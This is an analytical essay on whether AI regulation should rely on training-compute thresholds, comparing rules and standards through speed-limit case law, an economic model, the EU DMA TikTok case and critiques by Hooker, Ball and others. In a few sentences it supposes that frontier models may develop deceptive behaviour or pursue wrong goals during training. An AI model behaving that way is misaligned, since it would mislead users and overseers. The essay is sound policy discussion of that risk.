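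The court struck down the speed provision as too vague, by four votes to three. The majority held that an average motorist could not know what speed was lawful, and that the statute left a basic question of policy to individual police officers, judges and juries. The list of factors did not cure the vagueness, because the statute did not indicate how much weight each factor carried. Diver makes the same complaint about such lists. The majority added that working out a safe speed requires calculating sight and stopping distances. Highway engineers normally make those calculations once and post a speed limit.

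Chief Justice Turnage, dissenting, pointed out that drivers had apparently understood the provision for 43 years, although the national limit had supplied a number for about half of that time. Justice Regnier, also dissenting, thought the case was easy because a driver doing 85 on that road could not have stopped for an obstruction just over a hill. A standard can be vague in borderline cases and still be clear in an extreme one, and a standard for AI could be clear in the same way when a model plainly helps people make weapons.

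The legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. A later version of the statute, the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets limits of 70 miles per hour by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways, and 25 in urban districts. It also keeps the old duty to drive at a reasonable and prudent speed, but only below those limits. The court's decision was compatible with this combination, since it did not stop the state from punishing reckless or careless driving.

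The court was applying Montana's constitution to a criminal offence that any motorist might commit. A company with specialist lawyers and a civil duty to publish a safety report could expect less sympathy from a court. Still, a developer that asked a regulator how capable a model could be before it posed an unreasonable risk might get answers much like the attorney general's.

### Equal treatment and cheap checks

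With a numerical limit, all 190 officers should give the same answer. Two developers that each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model likewise have the same status under California's SB 53, whether or not officials trust them, and neither can gain an exemption through better connections. This equality is limited, because two equally dangerous models can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

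Korobkin notes that an official with a personal agenda can misapply either a rule or a standard, but an error in applying a rule is also more obvious and easier to correct on appeal. If an agency wrongly treats a run of 9 × 10^25 operations as exceeding 10^26, the developer can take the calculation to a court, whereas to challenge a wrong finding of unreasonable risk it has to contest a judgment with experts of its own. Clear rules should also keep more disputes out of court, because the two sides are less likely to disagree about who would win.

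Checking a model's training compute takes less work than testing the model. An official can estimate a language model's training compute with a short multiplication, then check the result against the number of chips and the length of the run. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and time for each model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on models that predictably pose no such danger.

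### What a wrong guess costs

The economists Maciej Kotowski and Richard Zeckhauser and the law professor David Weisbach put the argument about timing into mathematical form. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, have banks and polluters in mind, but the set-up carries over to AI developers. Each firm either takes a costly precaution or does not. The precaution is worth B to everybody else and nothing to the firm. It costs some firms a little, c_L, and others a lot, c_H, with

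c_L < B < c_H.

The regulator would like only the low-cost firms to take the precaution. It can't see which firms those are and has to set one requirement for all of them. Taxes and damages, which could separate the low-cost firms from the rest, are unavailable.

Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement first and every firm complies. If p is its estimate of the chance that a firm has low costs, it should require the precaution when

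p × (B − c_L) ≥ (1 − p) × (c_H − B),

that is, when the expected gain from low-cost firms at least covers the expected loss from high-cost ones. Under a standard, the firms move first. The regulator looks at what they have done and then sets the requirement. A firm that guessed wrong pays an adjustment cost, k, either to add the precaution late, on top of its normal price, or to remove one that it turned out not to need.

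With many small firms and a low k, the standard can do better than a rule. Suppose a precaution is worth $50 million and costs some firms $10 million and others $100 million, and adding it late or removing it costs $5 million. (The proportions are from the paper, but the dollar amounts are illustrative.) If the regulator has no idea what share of firms have low costs, its best rule is to require nothing, which gains nothing. Under the standard, low-cost firms take the precaution at once and the others wait, so the regulator can see how many firms have low costs. It then requires the precaution if more than 55 per cent have taken it. After adjustment costs, the average gain is about $7.6 million per firm. The gain is smaller if the regulator starts with a better idea of the firms' costs, because it has less to learn.

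This advantage disappears once k exceeds c_L. A low-cost firm that has taken the precaution will then keep it even if the regulator requires nothing, because removing it costs more than it saves. The regulator's best response is to excuse everybody else. Low-cost firms can foresee that, so they have no reason to take the precaution in the first place. All firms then act alike, so the regulator learns nothing from watching them, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

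The version with one large firm is closer to frontier AI, where a few companies carry out most of the largest runs. Suppose the precaution is now worth $75 million and is equally likely to cost the firm $10 million or $100 million. A rule requiring it gains $65 million in the first case and loses $25 million in the second, an average gain of $20 million. Now suppose the regulator uses a standard instead, and adding the precaution late costs an extra $70 million. Even if the firm's costs are low, late compliance would cost $80 million for a benefit of $75 million, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits would not require it. The firm knows this from the start, so a strict standard is not a credible threat. The firm skips the precaution, and the average gain of $20 million is lost.

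The rule does not always do better. If the adjustment cost is $20 million, the threat becomes believable and the firm can do best by taking the precaution at the outset. The regulator then sets a lax requirement. A low-cost firm leaves the precaution in place and a high-cost firm pays to remove it. The average gain is $22.5 million, slightly more than under the rule. Kotowski and colleagues reach this result by assuming that the firm and the regulator settle on the best outcome when several are possible.

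For an AI developer, k depends on the duty. If the law requires a company to keep certain biological data out of training, and the company learns this too late, it may have to train the model again. If the law requires protection against theft during the training run, late compliance may be worthless because the thieves already have the model. A regulator facing a finished model would have to order a second run or leave the duty unenforced, and the company could plan on the regulator not enforcing it. These duties favour a rule. Filing a notice, publishing a report or testing a finished model costs little more late than early, so the adjustment-cost argument gives much weaker support to a conclusive threshold for those duties.

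This argument fits existing law rather awkwardly. Under the state laws, crossing the conclusive threshold mostly triggers publication and reporting duties, which are easy to take up late. It suits the Treasury's investment ban better, since an investor who learns of the ban after buying a stake may have to sell at a loss.

The economic model also assumes that the regulator knows a precaution's benefit but not its cost. Kotowski and colleagues admit that knowing the benefit may be a formidable requirement in practice. An AI regulator may be just as unsure how much danger a precaution would prevent, and could learn more about that by waiting. The rule in their model also specifies the precaution itself, whereas a compute threshold may only identify who has duties. A large Californian developer can know on the first day of a training run that it needs a safety framework without knowing how thorough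 the framework must be.

The model also leaves out evasion of the rule. In Korobkin's example, a party host faces a limit of 100 decibels and plays his stereo at 99, however miserable the neighbours are. A developer could likewise stop just short of a compute threshold. For cases with more than two levels of precaution, Kotowski and colleagues suggest a mixed approach in which a rule first excludes the lowest level and a standard then settles how much more firms must do.

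### Why 10^26 and not some other number

Any exact number is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. Nobody can explain why a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations belongs in a special class and one trained with 0.99 × 10^26 does not. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn quote a critic at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, who called SB 53's threshold "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk". The critic was also objecting to compute as a proxy, which is a separate complaint that depends on evidence about models. The objection to the exact figure would arise even if the proxy were perfect.

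Speed limits have the same problem. Nobody can prove that 70 miles per hour is right for a Montana highway and 71 is wrong. Yet the legislature can explain why drivers need a number, why it should be much lower in towns, and why neither 30 nor 130 would make sense on an open road. These reasons narrow the choice to a range, but the legislature still has to pick one number within it because a driver can't obey a range. A driver going 71 has only a small complaint, since slowing down is easy.

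For compute, this reply is a good answer to someone who would have preferred 1.1 × 10^26, but it does not explain why American states chose 10^26 when the European Union chose 10^25. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn complain that neither side has elaborated on its reasons. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported for the largest training runs, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how early in that growth the duties should begin, and lawmakers can give reasons for their choice.

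The Montana court used "arbitrary" in another sense. It feared that enforcement would vary with the officer on duty, and a fixed number reduces that risk even if the exact number is a matter of convention. A developer just above the threshold can fairly call it arbitrary, but the developer knew what the threshold was before starting training.

### How far supporters would go

Lawmakers have been more willing than commentators to let a compute threshold determine a model's legal status, as the three state acts and the Treasury's ban show. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point", but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

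Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept much of the argument for a clear line but reject training compute as the measure. They list alternatives, including benchmark scores, revenue and number of users, without choosing one. The case for certainty would favor whichever of these a developer could know before committing its money. That counts against benchmark scores, which are known only after training, and against the number of users, which is known later still.

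Few writers want compute alone to decide whether a developer may release a model. Transformer defends compute thresholds more strongly than most, but still calls that idea "foolish" because many large models may not pose the dangers the threshold is meant to address. It argues that any restriction on release should depend on tests of the model itself.

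## The case for using the number only to start an inquiry

Heim and Koessler defend a more general version of Transformer's view that restrictions should depend on tests of the model. They regard training compute as the best available measure for identifying models that deserve official attention, but a poor one for deciding which safeguards a model needs. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law-journal article, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues likewise call for "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and for a way to update the number. Heim co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent endorsements.

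Heim and Koessler favor compute partly because the figure is available early, which also matters to supporters of conclusive thresholds. They add that outsiders can check it. A cloud company that rents out chips can tell how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design. More compute also costs more money. At their optimistic 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate test of size.

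They also think compute is hard to game. A developer may be able to lower its model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less capable. But a developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26 avoids the law's duties only by accepting a weaker model than it would get by training longer with the same methods.

### Three steps from compute to risk

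More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks. Greater ability tends to make a model more dangerous if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because each of these three links is only a tendency.

The slack in the links adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link is a correlation of 0.8 and that compute affects risk in no other way. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk is then

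0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

and compute explains only about a quarter of the variation in risk. A perfect test of capability would skip the first two links and explain nearly two-thirds.

Even that test would miss a good deal, because risk also depends on conditions outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and can, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

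### Five questions for the drafter

Heim and Koessler break the design of a threshold into five questions:

1. Which risks should the law counter?
2. Which models could pose those risks?
3. What can officials measure that corresponds to features of those models?
4. At what value of that measure do models start to pose the risks?
5. What must developers above that value do?

In their answers for frontier AI, the risk is large-scale harm to society, the models covered are advanced general-purpose ones, the measure is training compute, the threshold is a figure such as 10^26, and the duties include reporting and evaluation.

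A different answer to the first question can change the answers to all the others. Small models can infringe copyright too, so a compute threshold would not help a law aimed at that risk. If the risk is discrimination in hiring, the law should focus mainly on how employers use AI. The third question is harder to answer for specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. They need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and their abilities depend much more on data quality. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many developers. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold for biology made sense, although Executive Order 14110 had one and the Treasury's investment ban has one now.

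The fourth question requires choosing which mistakes to risk. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would focus on new models with unpredictable abilities, but might miss dangerous models that already existed. A threshold below it would leave a margin of safety, but would burden developers whose models later turned out to be harmless.

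Their main principle answers the fifth question. A crude measure should trigger duties that are relatively cheap and less final, while expensive or final duties need a measure closer to the risk itself. All else equal, a stricter duty also calls for a higher threshold. The reason is the cost of false alarms. If only one in five flagged models is dangerous, a $100,000 duty wastes $400,000 for each dangerous model it catches, but a $20 million duty wastes $80 million. (These figures are invented.)

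An inexpensive requirement can be harder to reverse than an expensive one. Publishing a report costs little, but the developer can't take the information back. If tests show that a model is harmless, its developer can stop the expensive work of protecting the model's parameters from theft.

The American state laws fit this principle fairly well, since crossing their conclusive threshold mostly triggers publication and reporting. A supporter of filters can therefore accept a conclusive threshold if it only determines who must report or investigate. The Treasury's investment ban is harder to reconcile, because no test of the AI system can lift it. Its defenders could reply that the ban is meant to keep American money out of advanced Chinese AI in general, and that compute may predict how advanced a company is better than it predicts how dangerous one of its models is.

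Pistillo and colleagues also see a use for compute where no threshold exists. In a negligence case, a court could treat the amount of compute as evidence that the developer should have foreseen the harm. A regulator could use it in the same way when assessing a threat to national security. The court or regulator would then weigh compute as one fact among several in applying a standard.

### When safeguards can follow from the number

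Heim and Koessler argue that compute shouldn't determine safeguards, with two exceptions. One is for precautions that can't wait for tests of the finished model, such as security during training. A law can use the threshold to require these at once, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

They apply this to Executive Order 14110, which required companies only to report their security measures. They point out that a company would still feel strong pressure to adopt some, because it would not want to look irresponsible to the regulator. They think a company should be free to relax its security after showing that its model is safe enough.

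This exception works best for precautions that a developer can drop at little cost, such as guards and access controls, although the developer doesn't recover what it has already spent on them. It works less well where the adjustment cost that Kotowski and colleagues describe is high, as with a duty to leave certain biological data out of training.

The other exception is for a threshold so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. Heim and Koessler give the example of large compute providers, which they would require to verify their customers' identities. The argument applies less well to AI developers. If only a few rich companies exceed the threshold, unnecessary safeguards cost less in total and the companies can afford them, but compute is no better an indicator of which of their models are dangerous.

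A fixed threshold also comes within reach of more developers as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $19 million four years later. A lawmaker relying on this exception would have to keep raising the threshold or, like the American states, add a revenue test.

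### Contaminants and platform users

Regulators in other fields already screen with simple numbers. Heim and Koessler give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and investigates more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks. The EU's data protection regulation requires impact assessments from organisations that process data "on a large scale", and member states have turned that phrase into different numbers.

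These examples show that screening by number is ordinary practice, but they support screening by compute less strongly. A contaminant's concentration measures the harmful substance itself, and a user count measures how many people a platform reaches, while compute measures only an input to making a model.

The examples also differ in what the number determines. A contaminated site that exceeds the level may still turn out to need no clean-up. A platform with 45 million users must assess its risks, but the number does not determine what the assessment will find. The Digital Services Act is therefore a precedent for a threshold that conclusively triggers a duty to investigate, which is lighter than a duty to adopt particular safeguards.

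### What a flagged developer still has to guess

A pure filter gives developers as much certainty as a conclusive threshold does when their models fall below the number, but less when they fall above it. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in the EU knows that it will probably have to notify the Commission and test its model. But it doesn't know which safeguards the tests will lead to until it has paid for the run, and those safeguards may cost far more than the tests.

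The developer's uncertainty depends on how the law words the second stage. If a published rule says which test scores require which safeguards, the developer can plan for several outcomes. If the law only asks for safeguards appropriate to the risk, the developer faces the same kind of standard that Montana's drivers did.

The EU act classifies some models as having systemic risk and requires all their providers to reduce it, even when a model is classified that way only because of its training compute. Heim and Koessler concede that this may appear to go beyond their principle. They argue that the codes of practice, which spell out the act's duties, can and should make the required measures depend on evaluation results. They also rely on the provider's right to show that its model presents no systemic risk. On their reading, a provider that succeeds may stop further evaluations and drop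 its precautions.

An inquiry triggered only when a model exceeds the compute threshold can correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion. A dangerous model below the threshold is never examined unless the law provides another basis for an inquiry, as the EU AI Act does through designation.

### TikTok's attempt to rebut a presumption

If providers can almost never rebut the EU act's presumption, its threshold will work much like a rule. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), similarly uses presumptions to decide which large online platforms are "gatekeepers" with extra duties. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the DMA's presumptions.

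A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and hold an entrenched position or be about to. These are standards, and the DMA attaches numbers to each:

| Standard | What raises the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact | EU turnover of €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states |
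| Important gateway | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched position | Those user numbers in each of three years |

TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, and ByteDance didn't dispute in court that it met the thresholds. It argued that TikTok was exceptional, but in September 2023 the Commission rejected its arguments and designated it a gatekeeper without opening a market investigation, the fuller inquiry that the DMA allows. The General Court upheld the decision in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

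On market impact, ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was below the €7.5 billion threshold and that its high market value came mainly from China. The court held that the Commission was legally wrong to treat the turnover as irrelevant. But the error could not have changed the outcome, because ByteDance could use wealth earned in China to strengthen its position in Europe, where TikTok was growing fast.

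ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because its users had alternatives. About 82 per cent also used Instagram and 77 per cent also used Facebook. But the same data showed that, for every network compared, more than 65 per cent of users also used two others. If overlapping use were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network would be a gatekeeper. ByteDance also had not shown how much time people spent on each service. It claimed that, unlike Meta and Alphabet, it had no "ecosystem" of connected services, but gave no evidence of how its services related to each other.

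Its last argument was that TikTok was still a challenger because Meta and Alphabet had successfully copied it with Reels and Shorts. The judges replied that TikTok had strengthened its position despite those services and had reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Digital Markets Act* (2024).

The General Court held that, to get a market investigation, ByteDance had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that its arguments called the presumptions into question. ByteDance had wanted a lower standard, under which mere doubts, or evidence that looked sufficient at first sight, would be enough. The company did not have to disprove the presumptions conclusively, and it could use non-numerical evidence. But the judges refused to consider new comparisons of TikTok's size that ByteDance produced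 in court, because it should have given them to the Commission.

ByteDance pointed out that the Commission had accepted similar arguments from Microsoft about the size of its search engine, Bing, and its browser, Edge. The court found Microsoft's evidence much stronger. Microsoft had shown that Bing accounted for only 3.6 per cent of search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, and that Edge was ten times smaller than Chrome.

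ByteDance appealed. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers argued at the hearing that the law was over-inclusive because it was meant for entrenched giants but also caught fast-growing challengers. The Commission answered that TikTok's explosive growth was why the law should apply before the platform became untouchable.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the EU's highest court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi kept the standard of a high degree of plausibility. To protect companies, however, he would require the Commission to open a market investigation when a company meets that standard, although the DMA says only that it "may". The opinion doesn't bind the judges, but they follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times'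 *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

### From platforms to AI models

The EU AI Act borrows some of the DMA's language and, like the DMA, lets a provider present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its case is exceptional. But the General Court based its high standard on two words in the DMA, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and Article 52 of the AI Act contains only "exceptionally". Schrepel reports that Biondi called the court's use of that word unfortunate. If the standard really rests on "manifestly", an AI provider could argue that it faces a lower one.

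The Commission could reasonably reply that a platform has to call the presumption into question only strongly enough to obtain an investigation. Article 52 has no such middle stage. It requires the provider to demonstrate that its model presents no systemic risk, which could be harder.

Heim and Koessler's principle supports making rebuttal easier for AI models than for platforms. The DMA's user numbers measure something close to what that law is concerned with, since a service with 125 million users reaches many people. Training compute is a cruder measure, separated from risk by three uncertain links, so officials should be more willing to consider evidence against it.

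The TikTok and Microsoft cases also suggest that a provider is more likely to persuade the Commission by showing that its model is far behind the leaders on a broad set of tests than by arguing that the model is unusual in kind. Features that most large models share, such as rules against misuse, would probably help as little as TikTok's overlapping users did. A provider only slightly above 10^25 operations might also find it easier to persuade the Commission than one at 10^26, since the court gave weight to how far TikTok exceeded the thresholds.

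Timing could be the bigger obstacle. A provider presents its arguments with its notification, which may be due before training has finished. Heim and Koessler expect evaluations to show which models don't belong in the class, but nobody can test the final model until training ends. The Commission could solve this by accepting later evidence. If it refused and the courts treated Article 52 as strictly as the DMA, the provider could not rely on new test results when it sued.

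A court challenge is also slow. The General Court refused ByteDance interim measures and took eight months to decide the case, even under an expedited procedure. The appeal was still undecided when Biondi gave his opinion, more than three years after the designation. An AI provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

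## The case for judging capability, risk or the developer instead

Critics of compute thresholds often complain both that training compute is the wrong thing to measure and that a fixed number is the wrong form of law, whatever it measures. Lawmakers who accept only the first complaint need a better rule, perhaps one that counts dollars or users, but those who accept only the second need a standard.

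Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who want a bright-line rule based on something other than compute, make only the first complaint. They also worry that a company might stop training at the compute threshold and release a model that is more biased and error-prone than it would have been after a longer run. Most other critics mix the two complaints, and it is usually clearer from their proposed remedies than from their criticisms which one matters more to them.

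### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is the most detailed proposal for a better rule. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks, instead of regulating particular models. Ball has a stake in the proposal because he is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), and the proposal would almost certainly cover OpenAI.

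Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

They think spending would track risk better partly because training compute now explains less of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks with more time to think, so their abilities also depend on inference compute, the computation used to produce answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training compute was probably well below 10^26 operations. The American state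 acts count the operations used in later fine-tuning, which partly addresses this objection, but they don't count inference.

Some dangers also come from how a company works. A spy might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer might run hundreds of small models as a team. It might also have both a very capable model that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weak one that has it, which together could be more dangerous than either alone. A law that only compares each model with a threshold would miss these dangers. However, a law can use a model to identify the company and then regulate the company's conduct more broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan call that a sensible intermediate step, and California's SB 53 partly works this way.

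Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that training computation is hard to count. The law has to settle whether to include the computation used when one model writes training data for another, when a run crashes and restarts, and when a model keeps learning after release. Two states could answer differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in only one of them. A threshold based on spending would still require deciding what counts as research, but companies already keep accounts. They also expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would have to revise the trigger less often.

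Their proposal is still a rule. The legislature fixes the $1 billion figure in advance, the company knows its own budget, and no official has to decide whether the company is dangerous. A developer that spends $990 million is outside the law however reckless it is, so any general objection to fixed numbers applies equally here. The definition of covered research is vaguer, since it depends on whether the work has the "express or foreseeable aim" of matching typical human abilities across many tasks. A company that makes driving software could dispute that its work has this aim, but OpenAI plainly could not.

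### Small firms and large budgets

Spending, like compute, measures what goes into a model. A laboratory with 40 employees that trains a dangerous model for $50 million would fall outside Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule, whatever the model's properties. They admit this, and think that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They have no firm answer for the rest, beyond investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

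A working group that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened in 2024 was wary of developer-based thresholds for this reason. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group thought that thresholds such as employee headcount "may inadvertently ignore key players" and that training compute may be the most attractive option. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), their comments on an earlier version of the report. They think the distinctive problems of frontier models come from the models themselves, while the developers vary a great deal.

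The warning applies more to headcount than to research spending, because a small team can have a very large training budget. Revenue, another way to define a large developer, has a similar weakness. SB 53 sets a threshold of more than $500 million a year for developers that the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* calls "well-resourced". A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spends half of it on training and sells nothing would not meet that test but would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

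A company could also try to split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Courts and regulators have long been able to treat linked companies as one, for example under the common-control tests in banking law. Those tests often require judgment, so regulators would have to apply something closer to a standard to companies that tried to evade a clear spending rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier and expect that a sham split by any of them would be obvious.

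### Hooker and Cohere on fixed numbers

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that better data and training methods have made the link between compute and risk uncertain, and that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also objects to "hard-coded" numbers as a form of absolutism.

Hooker accepts some fixed numbers, including speed limits, blood-alcohol limits for drivers and the birth weights at which hospitals give babies extra care. She thinks these work because the underlying quantities are stable and roughly follow a bell curve. The compute used for AI models is heavily skewed, and its relationship to performance changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to end up at the wrong level.

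Whether the quantity is stable matters more here than whether it follows a bell curve. A legislature could keep a fixed threshold for a skewed quantity that didn't change much, and a speed limit would make sense whatever the distribution of drivers' speeds. But the point about change is strong. When Hooker wrote, no deployed model was known to exceed 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 81 models above that number by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25.

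She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Officials would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks that concern them, and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent. They might rank specialised models, such as biological ones, separately. The European Union already defines the risk of poverty similarly, as an income below 60 per cent of the median, so the line rises as incomes do.

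If developers release 200 models in a year and officials examine the top 5 per cent, officials will examine ten models, whether none is dangerous or thirty are. Hooker thinks a predictable number would help new government safety institutes build expertise. But the number depends heavily on which models officials rank. If they also counted small variants and the total rose to 2,000, they would have to examine 100.

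This is still largely a rule, because once officials have chosen the index, applying it takes only measurement and arithmetic. But it is less predictable than a compute threshold, because a developer planning a training run would have to guess how its model will rank against rivals' unreleased models. Hooker also wants the index to change as governments' concerns change. The more freely officials can change it after a run has begun, the more the system resembles a standard.

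Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer, relies heavily on Hooker's essay. Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the AI company's research group, so the two works don't provide independent support. The primer goes further towards case-by-case judgment, suggesting that officials adjust thresholds and also consider where people use a model, what types of harm it could cause and how many people it could affect. It compares measuring risk by compute to measuring electrical danger by wattage, since the same wattage could power a refrigerator or run through a loose live wire. A model that searches a historical archive likewise poses different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' medical notes.

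The primer presents these judgments as a complement to compute and doesn't say how to weight them. An official who had to combine them would face the problem that the Montana court found in a list of factors for safe driving. The information also comes late, because a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may have thousands of customers, and neither the developer nor the regulator can know all their uses before release.

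Arnold and Bernardo accept that any compute threshold will become obsolete, and they propose the simpler remedy of updating it. A competent agency would review the threshold on a regular schedule, and a purpose clause would limit what the agency may do. The clause might let the agency extend coverage only to the most advanced models in some field or to those that substantially increase a named risk. Developers would still know the current threshold. It could be set at the wrong level between reviews, however, and Arnold and Bernardo warn that legislators tend to leave out provisions for updating unless someone presses for them.

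### Newsom's veto

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined a rule for coverage with a standard for conduct, as the later state acts did. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Arnold and Bernardo found no updating mechanism in the bill's final draft except an adjustment for inflation.

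In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. These are objections to using cost and compute as the measure. He also wanted a law that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy", which is closer to an objection to fixed rules.

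He didn't propose a test of his own, but he named three things the bill ignored: whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. If a statute used these factors, someone would have to judge each deployment. A legislature could remove some of that judgment by listing the covered uses in advance. Colorado did so in a 2024 act, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe as covering systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare.

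Newsom's three factors fit those harms better than they fit the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Someone could use a chatbot to plan a biological attack without installing it in a hospital or giving it private records. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the related point that a model's tendency to deceive people would already have formed in training, and that its users would have little ability to detect it.

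Newsom also complained that SB 1047 applied strict requirements to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a fair objection to over-inclusion, but the bill regulated developers and companies that supplied computing power, so an ordinary business using a large model would not have had to comply for each simple task. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold but much lighter duties. He may therefore have objected to SB 1047's duties at least as much as to its threshold.

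### Small systems in use

Some critics object more to the attention large models receive than to which of them a law covers. Van der Geest (2025) argues in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that rules about compute distract governments from small systems that already affect people's lives. Her main example is an algorithm the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It needed only modest compute and used personal details such as dual nationality and income. It wrongly flagged many people from minorities and low-income families, which led to unjust debt collection, family separations and suicides.

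No plausible compute threshold would have covered that system. Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, wants officials to ask what decisions a system informs, whom it affects, how severe and preventable the harm is, and what safeguards exist. That seems right for welfare, policing or healthcare. Transformer defends compute thresholds but agrees that they do little about racial bias or non-consensual sexual images, which need other laws.

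A government can have both kinds of law. The EU AI Act regulates some systems based on how people use them, regardless of their compute, and has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Addressing frontier models in one law also doesn't imply that other issues are unimportant. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the working group's final report, explicitly leaves aside effects on jobs and the environmental impact of data centres.

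The distraction argument is stronger when applied to staff. Hooker notes that governments are short of people with technical AI experience, and according to the Cohere primer, safety teams inside companies may have to drop work on bias and misinformation to deal with hypothetical risks. If a regulator has ten specialists and assigns eight to frontier models, the two kinds of law do compete for staff. But neither Hooker nor the primer measures how much effort compute thresholds have diverted, and a regulator would probably need more staff to judge thousands of deployments one by one. Van der Geest herself would keep compute as one input among many.

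Laws about use can also cover far more than legislators intended. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on people's access to jobs and services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm affects who sees the ad.

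### Capability as the trigger

A test of what a model can do should reveal more about its dangers than its training compute or its developer's budget would. Arnold and Bernardo think capability tests are also more likely to remain useful as training methods change, but harder to define and carry out. The EU act's underlying standard is already based on capability.

A capability test can't determine which duties apply at the start of a training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a model's abilities to be especially difficult to establish even during the run, and sometimes they may not be known definitely until training ends. This is a serious gap if the law is meant to protect a model from theft during training or to detect deceptive behaviour that develops during it.

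Even after training, a model's test score depends on how hard the evaluators try. They can give the model more time to think, let it search the web and run programs, or connect it to software that breaks a task into steps. Suppose a law covers any model that solves half the problems on a hacking test, and one model solves 35 per cent with an hour for each problem and 60 per cent with a day. The developer would prefer the one-hour test, while a determined attacker might spend a week. A legislature could specify the time, tools and number of attempts, but better methods would soon make those rules outdated. If it asked only for a "reasonable" effort, experts for the two sides could disagree about nearly every borderline result.

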